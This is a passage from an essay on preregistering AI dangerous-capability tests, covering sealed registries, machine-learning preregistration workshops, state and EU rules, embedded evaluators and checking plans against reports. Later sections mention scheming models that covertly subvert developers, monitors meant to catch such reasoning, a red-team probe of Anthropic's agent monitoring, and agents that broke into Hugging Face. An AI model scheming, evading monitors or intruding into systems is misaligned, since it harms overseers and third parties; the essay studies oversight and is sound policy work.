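Testers could still disguise duplicate plans by describing them differently. AsPredicted partly addresses this with software that flags plans that are too similar and links plans for similar studies filed within days of one another, according to *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique* (Simonsohn, 2024). The software has to read the plans, so a registry that held only hashes could not compare them this way. Holding the full plans would make the registry a target for hackers. An escrow holder could compare the plans privately and publish only the number of near-duplicates.

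The index also needs a date on which each plan will become public or be reviewed. The preregistration site OSF announced in May 2015 that it would stop accepting permanently private plans and would make new plans public within a year, but users objected. Fitneva (2015), in *Re: Important Update to Registrations on OSF*, explained that a developmental psychologist may need more than a year to find enough children. Chris Chambers, of Cardiff University, was planning a study of some 50,000 people that would last about four years, and he did not want participants to read its hypotheses before it ended.

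Chambers proposed letting researchers choose the opening date and postpone it, as long as the public record showed each new date and the reason for it. Macartan Humphreys, another participant, suggested that a board could examine requests for very long periods of secrecy, or that every 12 months a plan could open unless its researchers asked for more time. OSF settled on a limit of four years. According to *Registration and Preregistration FAQ's*, that limit still applies, and basic details of a registration remain after it is withdrawn.

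Four years of secrecy is too short for some biological details, so a registry of danger tests could combine the two proposals. The public would see every postponement and the reason for it, as Chambers suggested, and a reviewer who had read the plan would have to approve each one. Chambers expected researchers to avoid dates that their colleagues would find ridiculous, but that embarrassment may not deter a developer with a product to protect.

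The opening date should also not depend on an event that may never happen. In the United States, the government ordinarily waits to post the registration of a trial of a new medical device until regulators approve or clear the device, and must then post it within 30 days, according to the rule as published by FindLaw. If regulators never approve or clear the device, that deadline may never arrive. Similarly, a registry that opened plans on the day of a model's release might never open the plans for models that a company uses only internally.

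Finally, the registry should publish the number of open, sealed and overdue entries for each developer. If one developer has opened 28 of its 30 plans and another has opened five, readers can ask why without seeing any hazardous details. Economists already do something similar with the American Economic Association's public registry. *BITSS AM 2026 slides* (2026) describes a project to measure what share of registered hypotheses have results available after eight or nine years, and to find out what prevents researchers from reporting the rest.

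Strict rules could discourage testers from registering at all. In the OSF discussion, Rebecca Willén doubted that her supervisors would have agreed to preregistration without a promise of privacy. Developers deciding whether to register voluntarily may have the same reservation. Letting them seal the contents of a registration, but not hide that it exists, would address their main legitimate concern.

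### Gaps that point to hazardous research

A public registry could help an attacker. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher warns that leaving out hazardous research could create obvious gaps, which a novice could fill in to find dangerous directions. Scher adds that researchers who register a study and then don't publish it may reveal too much.

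Scher suspects that the argument about holes "proves too much", since it implies that any clear picture of a research field is harmful. That doubt is justified for broad categories. Developers already say in their system cards that they test for biological and cyber threats, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from an entry marked "biology, sealed". A detailed index is riskier, because if it listed nine steps in making a virus separately and omitted the tenth, an attacker could learn from the omission where to look.

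The index should use broad labels and include every assessment, so that omissions don't reveal which work is most dangerous. Developers also shouldn't let a test's result determine whether its plan stays secret. If they published plans after reassuring tests and kept them sealed after alarming ones, an attacker could work out which models were worth misusing. Developers can weaken that signal by registering, before the test, when they will review the plan's secrecy and what would justify extending it.

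Even a broad index of sealed plans may reveal a little, but without one, testers could seal eight plans, open one and never account for the rest. Hidden results are the greater danger because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with weak safeguards, whereas an attacker who learns that a sealed biology test exists still lacks the method. Scher opposed a registry overall, mainly because of its cost and the difficulty of persuading enough researchers to take part. Both problems should be smaller for dangerous capability assessments, since only a few developers and evaluators carry out most of the important ones.

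## Registered reports at machine learning venues

Aaron Scher doubted that enough researchers would take part in a registry of AI safety experiments. Three machine learning workshops between 2019 and 2021 provide some evidence of how willing they are, because the organisers accepted papers before researchers had run the experiments.

### Three workshops

Machine learning reviewers often favour methods that beat the best previous score on a public benchmark. Authors tend not to report ideas that fail, so other groups waste time trying them again. The workshop organisers hoped to change this by having reviewers judge the plan.

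The first workshop took place at ICCV, a computer vision conference. In *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019) invited authors to submit a plan by 20 July, before running any experiments. Reviewers would consider whether the planned experiment could prove or disprove a hypothesis, and the organisers welcomed negative results. Authors then had 11 weeks to run the experiments.

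The second and third workshops were part of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In *The pre-registration experiment*, Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) called the computer vision trial a success and proposed a full pilot. The organisers' website for the 2021 workshop, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, sets out the rules. A proposal could be up to five pages long and could not contain experimental results. Reviewers had one week to read the proposals, and authors had another week to reply. After the workshop, authors could submit a full paper with results to PMLR, a conference proceedings series. A second review was to check that authors had made a good-faith attempt to complete the planned experiments.

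| Workshop | Plans accepted | Time for experiments | Papers in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCV 2019 | Not stated | 11 weeks | 5 |
| NeurIPS 2020 | At least 24 | Not stated | 23 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 10 | 28 weeks after acceptance | 3 |

The 2019 figure comes from CVF's *Should We Pre-Register Experiments in Computer Vision?* (2019), the workshop's page in the conference proceedings. The 2020 results appeared seven months after the workshop, in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021). At least one accepted plan is missing from that volume, which lists papers for only seven of the eight teams that presented their proposals in short talks. The organisers do not give the number of submissions for any year, but the ID numbers of the accepted proposals in 2021 run up to 29, which suggests they accepted about a third that year.

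The 2021 results are the most discouraging. Only three of the ten accepted proposals became papers in the results volume, according to *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021* (2021), an entry in the dblp computer science bibliography. Lack of time probably doesn't fully explain this, since authors had more than twice as long as in 2019. Some may have published elsewhere, which the workshop allowed. Others may have lost interest when their ideas failed, which would be the bias the workshop was trying to remove.

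It is also unclear how many hypotheses failed. NeurIPS's abstract for the organisers' talk, *Opening remarks* (2021), mentions a summary of positive and negative results from earlier papers but gives no figures. Until someone counts the results in the published papers, machine learning has no equivalent of the finding in psychology that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis.

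Lu, whose compression experiments relied on git for their dates, has published such a count for a single programme, in a permanent catalogue of every idea tried, including the failures. Of 18 concluded studies, 17 were negative, and a reader of an ordinary journal might have seen only the one success. Lu had expected most of the main group of ideas to pass. They were unusual ideas borrowed from physics, so their failure rate is weak evidence about machine learning in general.

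The organisers, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, called the 2020 edition a successful pilot in *The pre-registration workshop* and took requests for another as a sign of "strong community interest". dblp's *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists no NeurIPS edition after 2021 and gives no reason for the series ending. The fall from 23 results papers to three may have contributed to it.

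The workshops had little visible effect on journals or on how researchers work. In *The Case Against Registered Reports*, Gundersen (2021) checked the websites of the 20 top-ranked AI journals. Eighteen encouraged authors to share code and data, but none offered registered reports. Both the 2019 and 2021 workshops have papers in print, yet a 2023 article on language research remarked that they had seemingly not led to publications or a change in practice. That researchers in a neighbouring field missed the papers shows how little attention they received.

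### Tracks in software engineering

Registered reports have lasted longer in software engineering. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (Massacci and Mbaka, 2026) describes tracks for them at two conferences, MSR and ESEM. Reviewers there can give a plan "in-principle acceptance", which means a journal will publish the finished study if the authors follow the plan. But papers in these tracks are not part of the main conference programme and sometimes do not appear in the proceedings. Another 2026 proposal, *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments*, lists extra work and limited acceptance by journals among the format's disadvantages.

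Massacci and Mbaka want to replace the ordinary paper at ICSE, a leading software engineering conference, with two kinds. In the first year, researchers would publish a reviewed proposal with a detailed method. The next year, anyone could carry out that plan and submit a short report of the results. Reviewers could no longer demand a different method, because they could have objected when the proposal was under review. Massacci and Mbaka say they would bet money that most ideas will not work as expected when somebody other than the proposer tests them.

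Massacci and Mbaka's plan would routinely produce independent replications, which the NeurIPS workshops did not. It might also discourage researchers from proposing studies, since a richer laboratory could finish the experiments first. Massacci and Mbaka answer that the proposers would have a head start, but that may not help a small team whose rivals have far more computing power.

### A form that needs no reviewers

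Hofman and colleagues chose plain preregistration for predictive modelling partly because it is easier to organise. It only requires somebody to record the date, without the qualified reviewers that a registered report needs.

Researchers who build a predictive model usually divide their data into three parts. They fit candidate models to the training data, compare them on the validation data, and use the test data once to measure how well the chosen model works on new cases. If they adjust the model after seeing the test score and then test it again, the second score is likely to be too high.

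The form by Hofman and colleagues has two parts, which researchers complete at different times:

- **Part A, before training.** Researchers state the question, the outcome they will predict, the information the model may use, how they will set aside the test data, and how they will filter the data. They also name the measure of success and any simpler methods they will compare with the model.
- **Part B, after validation and before the test.** They describe the finished model and its settings, say whether they have accessed the test data in any way, list further analyses, and report changes to Part A.

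Researchers therefore do not have to guess which model will work best. They may explore as much as they like between the two parts, as long as they do not use the test data.

Part A matters because the definition of the problem can change the result as much as the model does. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of how widely people share social media posts. A model predicting whether a post will get at least ten shares can be nearly 100% accurate, mainly because few posts do. A model predicting the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result and describe sharing as highly predictable.

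Hofman and colleagues tried the form with six PhD students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from a survey of American high-school students. The students received the test data only at the end. Several found it hard to commit to their choices in Part A. One wanted to register two versions of the problem, and the researchers had to remind others to make a definite choice. Another student had registered a method for filling in missing answers and came to prefer a different one during training, but kept to the plan.

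Afterwards, the researchers asked what the students would do if the test score were lower than expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, which would make the next score unreliable unless they disclosed what they had done. Two of those three also thought they should be able to keep updating the registration. Five of the six students saw benefits in preregistration, so some approved of it without fully understanding it.

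The trial shows researchers can fill in the form quickly, but many would need training to use it properly. It had only six students and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the form makes published scores more accurate. Hofman and colleagues describe the trial as an initial investigation.

### The debate in language research

Researchers in natural language processing have argued about preregistration in more detail than most. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration, two of which reported preregistered studies.

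They drafted separate questions for different kinds of paper. For an experiment, authors would state their hypotheses, data, settings and analysis. Before an error analysis, in which researchers read a system's mistakes, they would say what errors they expect and how they will choose the outputs to read. Otherwise they could pick a few striking examples that suit their argument.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues preferred registered reports to plain preregistration. Reviewers can correct a faulty design before anyone pays for the computing, and authors with an accepted plan can take their time without worrying that another group will publish first.

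Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) replied in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* with a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Socart's best argument is that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. One convincing case is enough to show that a technique can improve a system, but to show that it never helps, a researcher would have to try every version of it on every kind of system and data. Negative results may therefore be rare in print because few researchers can prove them, and accepting papers in advance would not make them easier to prove.

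Socart also argues that preregistration could increase selective analysis, because researchers who publicly commit to a hypothesis will try harder to make it succeed. Søgaard and colleagues offer no measurements to support this. In comparisons from psychology, preregistered studies had either fewer positive results than other studies or about as many, which if anything suggests the opposite.

Søgaard and colleagues end with a compromise, requiring preregistration only where society can tolerate little risk of error, such as in legal and medical decision systems. Reviewers could then reject a paper that tests a hypothesis in such an area without a registered and reviewed plan. Authors could still publish exploratory work if they labelled it clearly.

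### Secret trial runs and other objections

The most serious objection to registered reports in machine learning is that experiments are quick to repeat. A researcher can run an experiment, see the results, and then register a plan as if the experiment had not been run. Lu's four pilot studies each took between about eight minutes and 3.4 hours, according to the project's catalogue. Søgaard and colleagues imagine the Greek physician Hippocrates with one hypothesis about the heart and another about the brain. He looks at a group of wounded soldiers first, then registers only the hypothesis that fits.

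Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nobody can prevent this, and say that researchers must trust each other at some point. Zeny has a better reply, which is to register before collecting the data. Suppose a researcher secretly tries 20 useless ideas, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one appears to work is about 64%. If the researcher then registers an idea that appeared to work and tests it again on the same data, it will probably appear to work again. On new data, it has only a 5% chance of doing so. Socart objects that most language researchers reuse existing data, so few could register before collection. That is true, but only the test set needs to be new, and researchers could still train on the old data.

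The workshops also gave authors less reason to cheat. The organisers had already accepted their papers, so a negative result would not prevent publication.

Much machine learning research is exploratory. Socart gives the example of a study of how a language model transfers knowledge between languages. The researchers could hardly have predicted which comparisons would be interesting. Zeny replies that such work need not be registered. But reviewers may come to trust registered papers more, and supervisors may then steer students away from exploration. The software engineering conferences have been more cautious, and their call for papers warns that reviewers often can't assess exploratory studies until they are finished, which makes it difficult to promise acceptance.

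A registered plan can also include some exploration. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) suggest that researchers who can't predict the best settings should register how they will search for them. They also recommend a multiverse analysis, which means reporting the result under every reasonable set of choices. This shows whether the conclusion depends on one convenient choice, which a registered plan alone can't show.

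Reviewers are scarce in a fast-growing field, and a registered report needs two rounds of review. Zeny argues that commenting on a short plan is quick compared with writing a whole paper, and that reviewers who return for the second round will read the finished paper faster. The 2021 workshop seems to have found enough reviewers. Its website lists about 70, who probably had around 30 five-page proposals to read. But they were volunteers at a small event, and recruiting enough people for an extra round would be much harder at a conference with thousands of submissions.

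The last common objection is that conference deadlines leave authors no time to run an experiment between two reviews. Gundersen points out that most AI conferences have one deadline a year and a single round of review. A conference with several rounds could accept the plan in one round and the results in a later one, but it would still have to decide how to handle authors who never finish. Gundersen thinks registered reports may therefore belong in journals, but concludes that there is no good case against them.

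### From publication to a release decision

The compromise that Søgaard and colleagues propose suits dangerous capability assessments well, because a mistake could do serious harm and the final run tests a definite claim. But the compromise is meant to prevent false positives, whereas the worst error in these assessments is to miss a dangerous capability.

Socart's point about negative results also applies here, because developers often hope to report that their model lacks a capability. Reviewers of a test plan should therefore ask whether the search is broad enough to support a negative conclusion, as well as whether the analysis is sound.

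The two-part form by Hofman and colleagues would suit Heron's testers with few changes.

| When | What Heron's testers register |
|---|---|
| Part A, before elicitation | The threat, how they will draw the 40 held-out networks, the scoring, the cut-offs of 8 and 3, and the minimum search effort |
| Between the two parts | Nothing new; they try prompts and tools on the 15 development networks and keep a log |
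| Part B, before the final run | The finished setup, the best score so far, any access to the held-out networks, and changes to Part A |

Part B would give readers a dated record of the setup as it was when the search ended. The question about access to the test data is especially useful because an employee who answers it falsely has made a specific false statement rather than just left something out.

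New test data would give less protection than it does in research, because a setup that really is weak will also do badly on new networks. The log and the minimum search effort help more against weak setups.

Reviewing a plan before the test could catch a weak setup or a badly chosen threshold while the testers can still change it. But the 2021 workshop took 33 days from the proposal deadline to its decisions, and OpenAI's longest gap between main model launches or updates in autumn 2026 was 22 days. Reviewers could not examine a separate plan for every model at that pace. They could instead review a standing plan once, then check only a short amendment for each new model.

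Massacci and Mbaka's idea of letting anyone carry out an accepted plan could also work for dangerous capability tests. A developer could publish the parts of its plan that are safe to disclose, and an outside team could run the test on the same model if given access to the model and any sealed tasks. Developers are unlikely to mind if someone else reports the results first, so they would worry less than researchers do about losing credit.

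Of the features of registered reports, the reward for authors carries over least to dangerous capability assessments. A journal can promise to publish a paper whatever the result, which removes much of the author's reason to prefer one result over another. Nobody can promise a developer that it may release its model whatever the test finds, because then the test would have no purpose. A reviewer could at most accept the method in advance, so that a developer who follows the plan need not fear later complaints that the test was too easy. The developer would still want a low score and would have as much reason as before to run the test in secret first.

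## Who could require a registered plan and check it

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to publish general safety policies and report on completed tests. As of December 2026, none requires a developer to file a plan for a particular test before running it. Regulators and outside evaluators could add that requirement to their existing arrangements.

### What governments require now

The European Union's code of practice has the most detailed rules on testing. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute. Developers that sign it must keep a standing safety framework and submit a Model Report before each release. The report covers risks, safeguards, the model's behaviour and outside evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview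 of the Code of Practice*.

The code also requires testers to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match what likely misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Qualified outsiders must run evaluations too. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, for a model "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

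These rules resemble parts of Heron's plan, but developers explain how they met them in the Model Report, after testing.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, adds that developers must regularly send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state.

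New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also covers safety policies and serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

The US government has its own testing framework, which the president ordered on 2 June 2026. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished it by early August, that it covers hacking ability, and that developers take part voluntarily. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to see the framework, the government released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

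| Law or framework | General safety policy | What developers report later | Plan for one test, before it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Required | Model Report before release | Not required |
| California, SB 53 | Required, public | Public summary before release; regular summaries to the state | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Required, public | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Not required |
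| Illinois, SB 315 | Required, public | Yearly independent audit of compliance | Not required |
| US voluntary framework | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A company could bind itself to registration by promising in its published framework to register a plan before every final test. SB 53 allows California to fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the state could enforce that promise. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise little.

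### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues describe the first trial, in March 2026, in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but they could not query the model involved.

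In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report. The company's other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months, and that Apollo may tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the terms:

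- Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
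- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The agreements also focus mainly on whether models behave as intended and how well OpenAI monitors them, rather than on dangerous capabilities.

An embedded evaluator could still help catch secret trial runs, which a timestamp cannot reveal, by looking for them in the company's computing records. The agreement would have to cover those records, and METR's access at OpenAI is limited to one training run and its monitoring.

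Access alone does not establish whether a model has dangerous capabilities, a point Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. An evaluator with access to every system could still search in the wrong place. Evaluators can register how they will search and which results they would consider alarming, even if the developer registers nothing.

Readers also need some assurance that the evaluator is independent. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked for full editorial control, time-limited redactions and protection from retaliation. The letter cites the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of suitable terms.

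Joe Bak-Coleman, one of the two critics who challenged the retracted replication paper, finds large gaps in that standard. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot stop evaluators from worrying that they will lose future access if they write a harsh report, which is a good reason to let outsiders see the plan and the report as well as the evaluator's verdict.

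### Claims that outsiders try to disprove

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The design concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

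1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

The design shares one important feature with preregistration. The developer commits to a claim before the outsiders report, so it cannot easily drop the third claim when an evaluator finds a counterexample.

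But a claim is only one part of a test plan. The second claim depends on what "strong" means, so the evaluators would still have to register which tests they will run, how much elicitation they will do and what they will count as subversion. The developer may also have seen its own results before choosing the claims. Apollo's design therefore counts as preregistration only if the evaluators add a dated plan for checking each claim and the developer discloses what it already knows.

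The third claim shows why the plan needs numbers. One clear attempt at subversion would disprove it, but verifying it is much harder. Suppose a company has records of 10 million sessions in which employees used the model, and an evaluator reads a random 3,000 of them and finds no attempts. At 95% confidence, almost 10,000 of the sessions could still contain one.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that verification is the right aim at present. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. It recommends that evaluators instead investigate the main questions creatively and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators did good work.

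Cotra's objection is strong for scheming, where nobody has settled on methods, and weaker for a test like Heron's, where a model either takes over a network or does not. Evaluators can also combine the two approaches by exploring freely, publishing what they find, and then registering a precise claim for the next round.

### A public registry

A government could also run a registry. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose national registries where developers would have to register a frontier model before releasing it. An entry would include the computing power used in training, the security measures, and the methods and results of the developer's evaluations. Developers would review their entries twice a year, and the government would keep sensitive information confidential.

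Their registry would receive methods and results together and hold no test plans. Adding a field for a plan would be easy, but the developer would have to fill it in before the final test, which may come months before release.

Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", where organisations would register new AI products and major updates and assess their psychological, ethical and societal effects before release. They could release a high-risk system only if it met thresholds set in advance.

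Hill's one-page abstract doesn't specify who would set the thresholds or check the results. The scheme is also stricter than the database it is named after, ClinicalTrials.gov, which records trials but doesn't decide whether a company may sell a drug. For danger tests, a registry that only keeps records would be a useful start. A government institute could run the public index of plans and either hold the sealed parts itself or leave them in escrow.

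In a draft published in January 2026, the standards body NIST compares documenting the criteria for an automated benchmark in advance to preregistering a scientific study.

### Comparing the plan with the report

Somebody then has to place the plan and the report side by side, list every difference, ask the developer for reasons and publish the list with the answers. In an invented example, the list for Heron might look like this:

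| Item | Plan | Report | Developer's reason | Checker's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 38 | Two had a fault that made them impossible to enter | Amendment filed before anyone saw scores; acceptable |
| Attempts per network | 5 | 3 | The release date moved forward | Not disclosed; makes a low score more likely |
| Token budget per attempt | 50 million | 50 million | None needed | Matches |
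| Networks taken over | 3 or fewer rules the capability out | 3 | None needed | Cannot support "ruled out" until the missing attempts are run |

The second row matters most. If Heron has a 10% chance of getting into a particular network on each attempt, it has a 41% chance of getting in at least once in five attempts, but only 27% in three. Someone who read only the report would see an accurate score from a weaker test.

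METR has done something similar with Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2026) received the complete sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions in the public version by four criteria, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions about another report. In these reviews METR compared a report with a fuller version and other evidence rather than with an earlier plan, but it had to do much of the work that checking a plan would require, including asking for reasons and telling readers where it relied on secret information.

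The checker should finish before the model's release, while the developer can still run any planned attempts that are missing. The checker needs access to the plan's sealed fields, so an embedded evaluator or a government institute is better placed than a journalist. Anyone can repeat the check on the public fields.

### Sanctions

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can enforce a civil penalty (Governor of California, 2025). Latham & Watkins puts the maximum at $1 million, which is about half what Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial cost, so it may not worry a large developer much. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

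Even a well-enforced registration rule would not determine what happens after a bad result. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, but it decides case by case, and no score triggers that power automatically. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* relays the objection that a warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation would halt a model because of an evaluation. The second claim is slightly too strong, given the Commission's power.

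Customers may be able to act sooner. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring companies that use frontier models to check that those models are registered, so a developer that didn't register its models would lose sales. Governments also buy models, and Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US law, including procurement law, already provides the authority for more rigorous evaluation. An agency could refuse to buy a model whose system card does not cite a registered plan, much as medical journal editors refused to publish unregistered trials.

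Whoever imposes the penalty should apply it to missing plans and hidden changes. If testers risk a fine for every change they disclose, they may keep running a faulty test or stop disclosing changes.

### Objections and replies

Registration takes time that testers could spend testing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that embedded assessments may displace other work, and suggest contract templates and a company employee who coordinates the review. The comparison should take little time. If OpenAI kept its autumn 2026 pace of five launches or updates in 75 days, with tests in three areas each time, a checker would have about 73 comparisons a year. At seven hours each, the longest that Goldacre and colleagues needed for a trial, the work would take about 510 hours, less than a third of one person's working year. Reading elicitation logs would take longer. The time needed for registration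 is a serious problem for an evaluator with only three days, unless a standing plan already exists.

Developers could also write plans they are sure to meet, with a cut-off no model could reach or wording so loose that nothing counts as a departure. Fines would increase the temptation to do this. A registry can reject plans with missing numbers and publish different developers' cut-offs side by side, which would make an absurd cut-off easy to spot unless it was sealed.

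Lawyers may advise a company to write down as little as possible. If Heron's developer registers taking over 8 networks as its threshold for danger, finds that the model takes over 9, and releases it with ordinary safeguards, the plan could be damaging evidence in a later lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance how to handle redactions and court demands. Lawmakers could also protect honest amendments, so that correcting a faulty test does not count as an admission. They should not protect a developer that ignores its own threshold, because registration is partly meant to discourage that.

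The most practical objection came from an assurance firm, which tests AI systems for clients. It told PRML's developer that its contracts already fix the criteria before testing begins. If so, a separate registry may add little for the client. It would still help outsiders, because they cannot see the contract, and the firm and its client can quietly agree to change it. The firm and client could easily solve this by timestamping a hash of the criteria when they sign, and again whenever they amend them.

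PRML's developer calls this the best objection so far and has set a deadline of 1 February 2027 to find out whether anyone needs the extra layer. The project will go into maintenance mode unless somebody requires a PRML receipt before accepting an evaluation, pays for work that uses the format, or builds it into a testing framework by then. The developer moved the deadline from 1 December 2026 and published a correction explaining the change.
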